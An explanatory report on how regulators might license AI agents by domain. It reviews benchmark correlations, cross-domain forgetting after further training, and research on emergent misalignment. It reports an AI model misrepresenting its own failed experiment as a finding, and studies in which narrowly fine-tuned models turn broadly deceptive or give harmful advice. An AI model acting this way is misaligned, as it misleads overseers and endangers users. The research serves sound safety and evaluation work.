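The research group Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data: benchmarks correlate more strongly when they cover models from a wide range of release dates. Epoch AI nevertheless combines many benchmarks into one capability score, using a method described by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their formula is a close relative of the item response model:

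score = exp(*α*(*C* − *D*)) ÷ (1 + exp(*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

Ho and colleagues used a single capability number for each model to fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained 81 percent of the variance on average. They acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and some of the errors are systematic. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

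Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions in these data. The first component accounts for about half the variance. The second is only borderline significant. Models score highly on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at video and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

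Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. It may be deep, with one underlying ability governing performance on tasks that look unrelated. Or it may be contingent, arising because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each ability separately. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

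Both explanations predict high correlations among the benchmarks that developers care about, but they make different predictions about subjects that developers neglect. If the contingent explanation is right, a model could be excellent at American tax law and poor at the pharmacy regulations of a small country, and its general score would not reveal the weakness. Training a model in one domain and testing it in another gives more direct evidence about which explanation is right than correlations do.

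The ranking of the leading models depends on the domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 domains, including law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering.

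### Why a good ranking is not a pass

A regulator usually needs to know whether a model is good enough, and correlations only describe how models compare with each other. Imagine two models, one with an ability of 1 in both law and medicine and the other with an ability of 0.5 in both. Law and medicine then rank the models identically. Suppose every question has *a* = 1, but the law questions are easier, with *d* = 2 compared with 0.5 for the medical ones. By the formula that Xie and colleagues use, the expected scores are:

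| Model | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of 1 | 95% | 82% |
| Ability of 0.5 | 92% | 73% |

With a pass mark of 90 percent, both models pass in law and fail in medicine. This would happen even if scores in the two domains were perfectly correlated.

A regulator could partly correct for this by working out how hard each test is. Epoch AI does something similar when it uses a separate curve for each benchmark to convert its general index back into an expected score. Some models will still score higher or lower than a benchmark's curve predicts.

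The median correlation in Xie and colleagues' data gives an idea of how large those errors can be. A correlation of 0.916 leaves 1 − 0.916² ≈ 16 percent of the variance unexplained. If medical scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, a prediction from law scores has a typical error of

15 × √0.16 ≈ 6 points.

Suppose a model is predicted to score 90 percent on a medical test with a pass mark of 85. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the model has about a one in five chance of failing. Most regulators would rather give it the test than accept that risk. Testing by subject is worthwhile even if medical competence isn't a separate ability, because the required level and the difficulty of the work differ between fields.

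### Is performance even within a domain?

Domain scoping also requires scores on different tasks within a domain to correlate, which they hardly did among Elstein's physicians. Epoch AI sorted its language model benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. (Its account of the method reverses these two figures, apparently by mistake.) This is some evidence that scores cluster by category. But some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, which makes their correlations very imprecise, and categories such as "reasoning" don't correspond to professions.

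Occupational benchmarks come closer to professional work. For GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks in 44 occupations from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They found that the best models of the time were approaching the quality of experts' work. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks to AI developers, has since extended the benchmark with its own tasks in the same occupations.

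| Model | Original tasks | Mercor's extended benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

Fable 5 ranked last of these five models on the original tasks and first on the extended benchmark. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.2, although both cover the same occupations. Harder tasks would lower all the scores, but that alone would not move a model from last to first. The original tasks are public, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones, some more than others. Five models of similar strength are too few for a reliable correlation, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate. Even so, if a regulator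 published the pharmacy examination in advance, candidates' rankings could likewise depend on how much they had practised its questions.

Some of the exam questions may also be bad. Xie and colleagues estimated *a* to be zero for 2,589 of the MMLU questions, about a fifth of the total, so higher ability did not help a model answer them. Professional law and virology had many of these. Models answered them correctly only 17 percent of the time, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so some of the official answers are probably wrong.

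Agents score much lower on larger pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project, such as an architectural design or an animation, at least as well as a paid professional did. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 did so on 15.8 percent of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent. When the index first came out, the best agent managed 2.5 percent. These percentages are not directly comparable with GDPval's, because the fields and scoring differ as well as the task size. Epoch AI argues that occupational benchmarks in general use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so a high score would not mean that AI can do the whole job.

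### Eleven tasks from one workplace

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which allows a comparison of different tasks within one organisation. The test consists of 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Epoch AI would hand over a task only to a model that met 100 percent.

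The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. This was true even within chart-making. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when Hong and colleagues gave the same model many examples of the house style and asked it to design a graphic, the result was cluttered and readers would have struggled to understand it.

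GPT-6 Astra made a more serious error in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model can therefore write the code for an experiment and still misread the result, though both are part of a researcher's job.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index. The tasks were few and came from one employer, so the exact scores will not carry over to a pharmacy or a law firm. Even so, the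 17-point gap is a reason not to use a general index to predict how well a model will do a particular job.

### Differences that cut across professions

Some of the largest differences in a model's performance across tasks have little to do with the profession. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure beyond software. Horizons were broadly similar for science questions, mathematics contests and software, but up to about 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. A model with a one-hour horizon on typical software tasks might therefore have a horizon of only a minute or so on tasks that require clicking through windows and menus.

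Computer use has improved a great deal since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a newer computer-use benchmark. That percentage can't be converted into a time horizon, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still predicts that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks will span several orders of magnitude.

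How well a model uses a computer affects its work in pharmacy, accounting and law, because all three involve websites and office software. The clinic's renewal agent might choose the right drug and diagnosis code, then enter them in the wrong boxes on an insurer's website. A written pharmacy exam would not reveal this weakness, but a test of form-filling for an accountancy firm might.

The form of the information can matter as much as the tool. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten language models three adapted psychological tests in both text and image form. The models generally did worse with images. In one test of spatial memory, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no new information. These are no longer the leading models, and newer ones may have less trouble with images. But the result illustrates how, even within medicine, an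 agent could handle typed laboratory results well and make mistakes with a scanned copy of the same page.

Even an accurate average score for a domain can hide important differences. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two models with the same mean score may fail on different tasks, one on the easiest and the other on the hardest. Suppose one pharmacy agent gets a quarter of the hardest fifth of cases wrong and makes no other mistakes, while another gets 5 percent wrong at every level of difficulty. Both score 95 percent. If a clinic sends the hardest fifth of cases to its staff, the first agent will make no errors on the rest, while the second will still get 5 percent of them wrong.

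## Does training in one domain carry over to others?

Models that do well in law tend to do well in medicine, but that correlation comes from comparing different models. A regulator who has licensed one particular model needs to know what happens when its developer trains it further. Suppose the clinic's renewal agent passes a pharmacy test in March, and in June the developer trains it on insurance claims. The transfer from claims to pharmacy is

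transfer = (pharmacy score after the training) − (pharmacy score before it).

To find out whether training in one domain raises or lowers scores in others, researchers train a model in one domain and test it in the others. They call a drop in another domain's score *forgetting*. A high correlation between domain scores across models doesn't settle the question, because it may only reflect developers' efforts to improve every subject.

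Most of these experiments train models on mathematics, because a program can check the answers. They compare reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates worked answers, often written by a stronger model.

### Training on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's solutions, while the other wrote its own and received a reward when the final answer was right.

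| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Health care examinations | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies learned mathematics, but only the one that imitated solutions got worse at all four other kinds of work. Huan and colleagues found a similar split among more than 20 existing models.

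The transfer index divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the copy trained with reinforcement learning, the index was 79.6 percent on other reasoning tests, but a single planning test accounts for most of that. The base model scored 10.7 on that test and the trained copy scored 65.4, a relative gain of 511 percent. Without it, the index would be about 15 percent.

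Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used reinforcement learning to train models separately on each of the six domains in their Guru dataset. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from another domain. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do) and questions about tables improved little without training in that same domain. The team attributes this to pretraining data, which contains so much mathematics, code and science that almost any reinforcement learning helps bring that knowledge out. If that is right, training in other domains will help least with subjects that are rare in the pretraining data.

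The Guru study may understate forgetting, because for each run the team kept the model version with the best average across all tests. A separate experiment did find forgetting when training used harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture. Scores rose by 5.9 points on a mathematics competition but fell by 9.2 on a basic programming test.

Neither team tested much professional work. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks, including some in law, medicine and finance. It compared 18 existing models before and after their developers trained them with reinforcement learning. Scores rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains the models were trained in and fell by an average of 3.19 points in other domains. But changes in other domains ranged from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 24, and the average loss has a standard error of about 3 points. That loss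 could therefore be due to chance, although 12 of the 18 models did score lower in those domains.

Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The mathematics copy improved at programming, but both it and the programming copy got worse at tests of professional and factual knowledge. The third copy, trained on knowledge questions from many subjects, improved at mathematics but also got worse at the knowledge tests. *Breaking Barriers* attributes this to the lack of a shared method among knowledge questions, since two programming problems have more in common than a legal question and a medical one.

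Its most direct evidence about professions is weaker than it looks. After a model was trained on finance, its score fell from 3.26 to 1.28 percent on a medical test and from 6.42 to 4.84 percent on a legal one. The medical test asks for yes, no or maybe, so guessing would score far above 3 percent. Both before and after the finance training, the model was probably failing to give answers that the scoring program could read.

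Training a model on a profession's material can also fail to make it better at that profession's tasks. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a medically fine-tuned model with its general counterpart on two tests of medical terms. The medical model did worse on both and was more overconfident.

### The same training, opposite results

The experiments so far mostly vary the training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Guru's) kept the training fixed and varied the model. Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT each received 200 steps of reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved on average in mathematics, but on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse.

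| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Calling a software tool | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Health care examinations | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Some of these changes, such as those on the health care examinations, are small enough to be due to chance. Google had also already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while this Qwen model had only been pretrained. But the tool-calling score rose by more than 8 points for one model and fell by more than 8 for the other, and a regulator will also encounter models that differ in their earlier training.

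Forgetting can disrupt an agent's tool calls. Before the training, when Qwen was asked for five facts about the appearance of axolotls, a kind of salamander, it made one correct call to a lookup tool. Afterwards it made the same call, then asked for the tool's output, invented further steps of the exchange and repeated the call. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but if the clinic's agent did the same with an insurance claim, it might submit the claim several times, even though its knowledge of drugs and diagnosis codes was unchanged.

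The experiment is also a partial check on Huan's, because both use the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection. Instruction-following rose slightly in the first experiment but fell by 6.6 points in the second, and the ability to spot false statements rose by 5 points in one and fell by 6.7 in the other. Even the untrained model's planning score was 10.7 in one and 54.3 in the other, so the way researchers run a test can affect scores more than the training they want to evaluate.

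Other work also suggests that carryover depends on the starting model. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) gave two kinds of small model the same general instruction training. A Qwen model lost up to 16 points on arithmetic word problems, while a Falcon model gained. In *Breaking Barriers*, mathematics training lowered scores outside mathematics by 1.81 points for one starting model and raised them by 1.41 for another. Hu and colleagues call their findings consistent across models because the gap between mathematics and everything else was about 5 points in both cases. But when deciding whether to permit an agent to work outside mathematics, whether its scores there rose or fell matters more than the gap.

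### How a model chooses a strategy

Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before the training and another 16 after it, then had another language model sort the answers by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming problem, the original model used three methods, and the trained model used one of those three in all 16 answers. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers took an approach that was missing from the original 16, but the original model may use those approaches too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

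Their mathematical model splits answering a question into two steps. Given a question *x*, the base model first picks a strategy *z* with probability π₀(*z*|*x*). It then carries out the strategy and gets the right answer with probability *R*₀(*x*, *z*). Only the strategies in the set *M*(*x*) can work on question *x*.

Training rewards whichever strategies work on the training questions *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. How far this affects a new question *x*′ depends on how similar the two questions are in the model's internal representation *φ*, which turns each question into a list of numbers. The overlap with training question *x*ᵢ is

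*c*(*x*′, *x*ᵢ) = ⟨*φ*(*x*′), *φ*(*x*ᵢ)⟩ ÷ ‖*φ*(*x*ᵢ)‖²,

where the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Each strategy's support is the sum of the overlaps for all the training questions on which it works. Let *S* be the set of strategies with the most support. If training runs to completion, the model abandons every strategy outside *S* and keeps the others in their original proportions. Its success rate on the new question becomes

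*R*(*x*′) = [sum of π₀(*z*|*x*′) *R*₀(*x*′, *z*) over *z* in both *S* and *M*(*x*′)] ÷ [sum of π₀(*z*|*x*′) over *z* in *S*].

Suppose a base model uses three strategies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training reinforces only the first two. Their probabilities become 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, and the third drops to zero. For simplicity, assume that a strategy that can work on a task always succeeds.

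| Task | Strategies that work | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 50% | 62.5% |
| B | Second and third | 50% | 37.5% |
| C | Third | 20% | 0% |

The model scores the same on tasks A and B before the training, so a regulator could not tell from its test results that the training will improve performance on one and worsen it on the other.

The example can also reproduce the contrast between Qwen and Gemma. Another model could start with the same probabilities but represent the questions differently, so that the same training supports its second and third strategies. Its success would then rise from 50 to 100 percent on task B and fall from 50 percent to zero on task A.

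Supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies that appear in the worked answers, even if others would also have solved the training questions. If every worked answer uses the first strategy, the model learns to use only that one, so it always succeeds on task A and never on B or C. Imitation can therefore beat reinforcement learning on tasks that suit the teacher's approach, but greatly harm performance on others. In the experiments, the Gemma model trained by imitation got worse on all 14 outside tests. The Qwen model got worse on ten, but it scored 56.1 on graduate-level science, compared with 47.3 after reinforcement learning. The teacher was a larger Qwen model, so its strategies may have been more familiar to the smaller Qwen model than to Gemma.

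Some of the damage may be superficial. Both imitating models scored zero on one science test, and a model rarely loses all its chemistry knowledge at once. The test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and models that imitate long solutions may have reached that limit before they answered.

The theory explains how the same training could push two models in opposite directions, but it can't yet predict the direction for a given model. Nobody has measured the overlaps for the 14 tests beforehand. The formula also describes an idealised end point that real training stops well short of, so a strategy will usually become rare without vanishing.

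### How far the model moved

Reinforcement learning may do less damage because it changes the model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with both methods, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar levels of success on the new task, the reinforcement learning versions had forgotten less. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had drifted from the original model's:

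drift = average over new-task questions *x* of Σ π₀(*y*|*x*) log(π₀(*y*|*x*) ÷ π(*y*|*x*)),

where the sum runs over possible answers *y*, and π₀ and π are the model's probabilities before and after training. The drift is zero if nothing has changed, and it is large if the trained model has become very unlikely to give answers that the original often gave.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to its existing behavior. Training on worked answers can move it much further away. To check that this distance mattered, rather than the training method, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy problem in which they could calculate the correct answers closest to the model's existing behavior. A network that imitated those answers forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. *ROSS* (2026) provides similar evidence from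 a newer model with 35 billion weights. Training on mathematics improved every programming and instruction-following score, and imitating the model's own successful answers improved those scores even more than the paper's proposed method.

A developer can measure drift without testing any other domain, so it could be a convenient trigger for retesting a licensed model. Drift accounted for 96 percent of the variance in forgetting in the toy problem and 71 percent in the language models. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation between drift and forgetting of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or 27 percent of the variance. A large drift is therefore a good reason to retest, though a small drift is weak evidence that retesting is unnecessary.

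### Do agents' skills carry over?

Reinforcement learning results are less favourable for agents, which have to act over many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one simulated environment at a time. Shopping training cut its success rate on household tasks from 25.8 to 10.8 percent, and household training cut its success rate on shopping tasks from 34.4 to 15.2 percent.

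The similarity between two environments did not reliably predict how much training in one would hurt performance in the other. One simulator, set in a science laboratory, has tasks much like the household ones, such as finding and moving objects. The model's success rate there fell from 18 to 10 percent after household training, but only to 13 percent after training on an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes. Liu and colleagues think that training preserves other skills better in environments that present more information and require longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish that, but the team tested part of the idea directly by adding irrelevant details to the shopping environment. After training there, the model succeeded at 17.8 percent of household tasks, compared with 10.8 percent without the added details, but this was still below its success rate before training.

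Earlier training also affects what a model forgets. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, puzzle training cut the original model's shopping score by 56 percent. The drop was 11 percent when they first fine-tuned the model on examples from three of the environments, which included shopping but not the puzzle. Shopping training slightly raised the original model's puzzle score but cut the fine-tuned model's by 36 percent.

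*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on a related task, predicting how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. Training a model only on command-line sessions raised its scores on software engineering, web search and a tool-calling protocol by 5 to 11.8 points. These gains began within ten training steps, which may mean the model was partly learning what the task required.

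Skills seem to carry over best between tasks with the same structure. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model in six negotiation environments. Practice at haggling in one marketplace raised its score in another from 0.174 to 0.491, the largest gain between any two environments. Practice at dividing up a set of items also carried over between tasks of that kind, though less. A profession usually includes tasks with several different structures, and other professions share those structures. For example, a lawyer may search case law and haggle over a settlement, and a purchasing manager also haggles.

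### The teacher matters more than the subject

Developers now often improve a model by *on-policy distillation*. A student model answers a practice question, and a teacher model scores each word by how likely it would have been to choose that word. Training then shifts the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the subject of the practice questions limits what the student learns.

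When the student and teacher models came from the same base model, training in one subject carried over to others. Students trained only on mathematics questions came close to their teacher's level in programming, and students trained on programming or science came close in mathematics. Weaknesses carried over too. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse at science than its student, and the student's science score fell whether it was trained on mathematics or science. When the teacher came from a different base model, students improved mainly in the subject they were trained on.

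The result matters most when developers combine several specialists, sending mathematics questions to a mathematics teacher and science questions to a science teacher. Li and colleagues found that each teacher affected the student in every subject. In one experiment, a larger share of mathematics questions made the student worse at mathematics. The science teacher was excellent at mathematics and, unlike the mathematics teacher, shared the student's base model, so the extra mathematics questions meant less training from the more useful teacher. The team warns that sending questions to specialists "should not be treated as a strict capability or safety boundary".

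These experiments used student models with up to 7 billion weights and no tools, so the effect could differ in a large agent. But they undermine an assurance that a regulator might otherwise accept. A developer who says that an update used only pharmacy questions has disclosed the subject of the training but not which model was the teacher, which may matter more.

### When would a permission need retesting?

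A permission based on a test should lapse whenever the developer changes the model's weights, whatever the new training covers, until the agent is retested. If the developer trains the clinic's agent on insurance claims, the agent needs a new test on renewals as well as on claims. If the developer switches to a different base model, the agent needs a full reassessment, because training that was harmless for the old model may not be harmless for the new one.

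The experiments suggest that the riskiest updates are narrow training on another model's worked answers and training with a new teacher that is weak in the licensed domain. Training on many domains at once seems safer. In the Guru study, a mixture of all six domains did about as well in each as training on that domain alone. Leading developers train on broad mixtures, so their own updates may cause less forgetting than these experiments suggest. The results apply more directly to a software company that fine-tunes a copy of a model on one hospital's records, because that training is also narrow.

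The new test should cover the agent's actions as well as its knowledge, since a written exam would not have revealed the axolotl failure. It should also compare the old and new versions case by case, because a better average would not make up for newly missing a dangerous drug interaction. When Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its average success on a set of programming contests rose from 19.7 to 31.6 percent. But on one problem that the original model had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts, the new one failed every time because all its programs were too slow.

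Software is easier to retest than a licensed professional. By the same calculation as for the pharmacists' patients, a tester would need about 430 cases per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in correct renewals from 95 to 90 percent. The tester would need fewer if both versions handled the same cases. A developer could run them overnight, though someone has to write new cases from time to time so that the developer can't train on them.

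An agent that fails a retest need not lose its permission permanently. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn, which made it worse at mathematics. A short refresher raised its mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. Because the refresher also changes the weights, the repaired model would need a full retest.

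## Do an AI system's failures stay inside one domain?

A short round of retraining can restore an agent's skill at renewing prescriptions, and a retest on renewals can confirm that it worked. But the retest wouldn't show whether the retraining had also made the agent more willing to falsify an insurance claim. A pharmacy regulator probably wouldn't test for that, because domain scoping assumes that a fault stays in the domain where it started.

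Some faults stay inside one domain. If the clinic's agent has learned an out-of-date maximum dose for one drug, the error will affect prescriptions for that drug and very little else, and a pharmacist would recognise it. But an agent may also have a tendency to deceive people or to put a goal ahead of their safety, and that could affect the prescription, the email and the claim alike. Any fault in the model will also be present at every clinic that runs a copy of it.

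### From insecure code to dangerous advice

In the standard experiment on dispositions, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. For example, it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1.

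Betley and colleagues tried three other kinds of training for comparison: secure code, examples of compliance with harmful requests, and the same insecure code given to users who had asked for it. None of them had a similar effect. The team therefore suspects that the model picks up the intent that the examples imply, which is probably malicious when a programmer slips a security hole into a stranger's code, but not when the programmer writes it for a security course.

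Other researchers have produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unsafe tips for extreme sports. Those models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time.

A vendor might accidentally train a clinical agent on such material by fine-tuning it on records or forum posts that no one had checked. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they trained models on real people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. They used either the most upvoted answer to each question or the most downvoted one. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. So training material need not be malicious to have this effect, and a fault learned from a subject outside an agent's license, such as chemistry, could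 appear in its licensed work.

### Why a narrow lesson might spread

A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by learning to give harmful advice about medicine alone or by learning to give harmful advice in general. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that the general solution is much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) summarises a related result, that the general solution consistently fits the narrow training data better. This makes some sense, since the narrow solution needs an extra condition about the subject, which nothing in the training data rewards the model for learning.

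In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for structure inside a model that different subjects share. At each layer, the model represents text as a list of 5,120 numbers. Nadaf had it read identical responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Any difference in the numbers must therefore come from the description. These differences define a few directions in the space of possible lists. The directions for four subjects, including code and sports, overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions would overlap by less than 0.001. This shared structure was there before the model received any bad training.

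Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples while removing those directions from its internal state *h* at every step:

*h*′ = *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*₁⟩*v*₁ − … − ⟨*h*, *v*ₖ⟩*v*ₖ,

where *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the shared structure. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When Nadaf added the shared directions to a model without bad training, up to 45.4 percent of its answers became misaligned.

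This is good causal evidence, but it comes from one model with 14 billion weights. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the intended bad behaviour, so the method didn't separate the narrow lesson from its spread to other domains. One result also contradicts the idea that implied intent is decisive. The model's free-form answers were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after training on the same code with an educational framing, which should have been harmless.

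### How evenly does it spread?

The headline rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf points out that the 20 percent rate for GPT-4o comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6 percent on a set of 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues found that harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the spread more thoroughly. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them on 3,202 items that cover eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out items from the subject of the training, so that a model trained on bad medical advice earned no marks for giving more of it. If a model shows some behaviour at rate *r* before the training and *r*′ after it, the shift is

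Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. A model that deceived in 50 percent of cases before and 71 percent after would have a shift of 0.42.

| Model | Average of eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
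| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers must be responsible. But the models differ greatly, and size doesn't explain the differences. The two newest models have the lowest averages, which is encouraging, though Qwen3.8-27B may be a special case. The team fine-tuned small add-on modules and left most of the original weights unchanged, and the add-ons may not reach the parts that matter in this model's unusual architecture.

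Gemma-4-31B has a low average despite a large rise in deception. Across these eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the new scale. A regulator who relied on a single "alignment" score could therefore pass an agent that had become much more deceptive.

Some of the shifts may come from lost skill. Ministral-3-14B also scored about 7 points lower on ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and a less capable model will say more false things even if its disposition hasn't changed. The team trained each model only once on each dataset, so a second run might give somewhat different figures.

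### Were the subjects ever separate?

Some critics think that the surprise comes from how people divide up subjects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 everyday prompts lay from the bad training data in the original model's internal space. If *h*(*q*) is the model's representation of prompt *q*, and *c* is the average representation of the training prompts, the distance is

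*d*(*q*) = 1 − ⟨*h*(*q*), *c*⟩ ÷ (‖*h*(*q*)‖ ‖*c*‖).

The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73. The relationship is probably weaker for any single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts at a time and reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest.

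They also noticed that the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice. When they rewrote advice as code or code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. Misalignment also seemed to have no single direction. In one model, the directions produced by medical and financial training had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it more misaligned.

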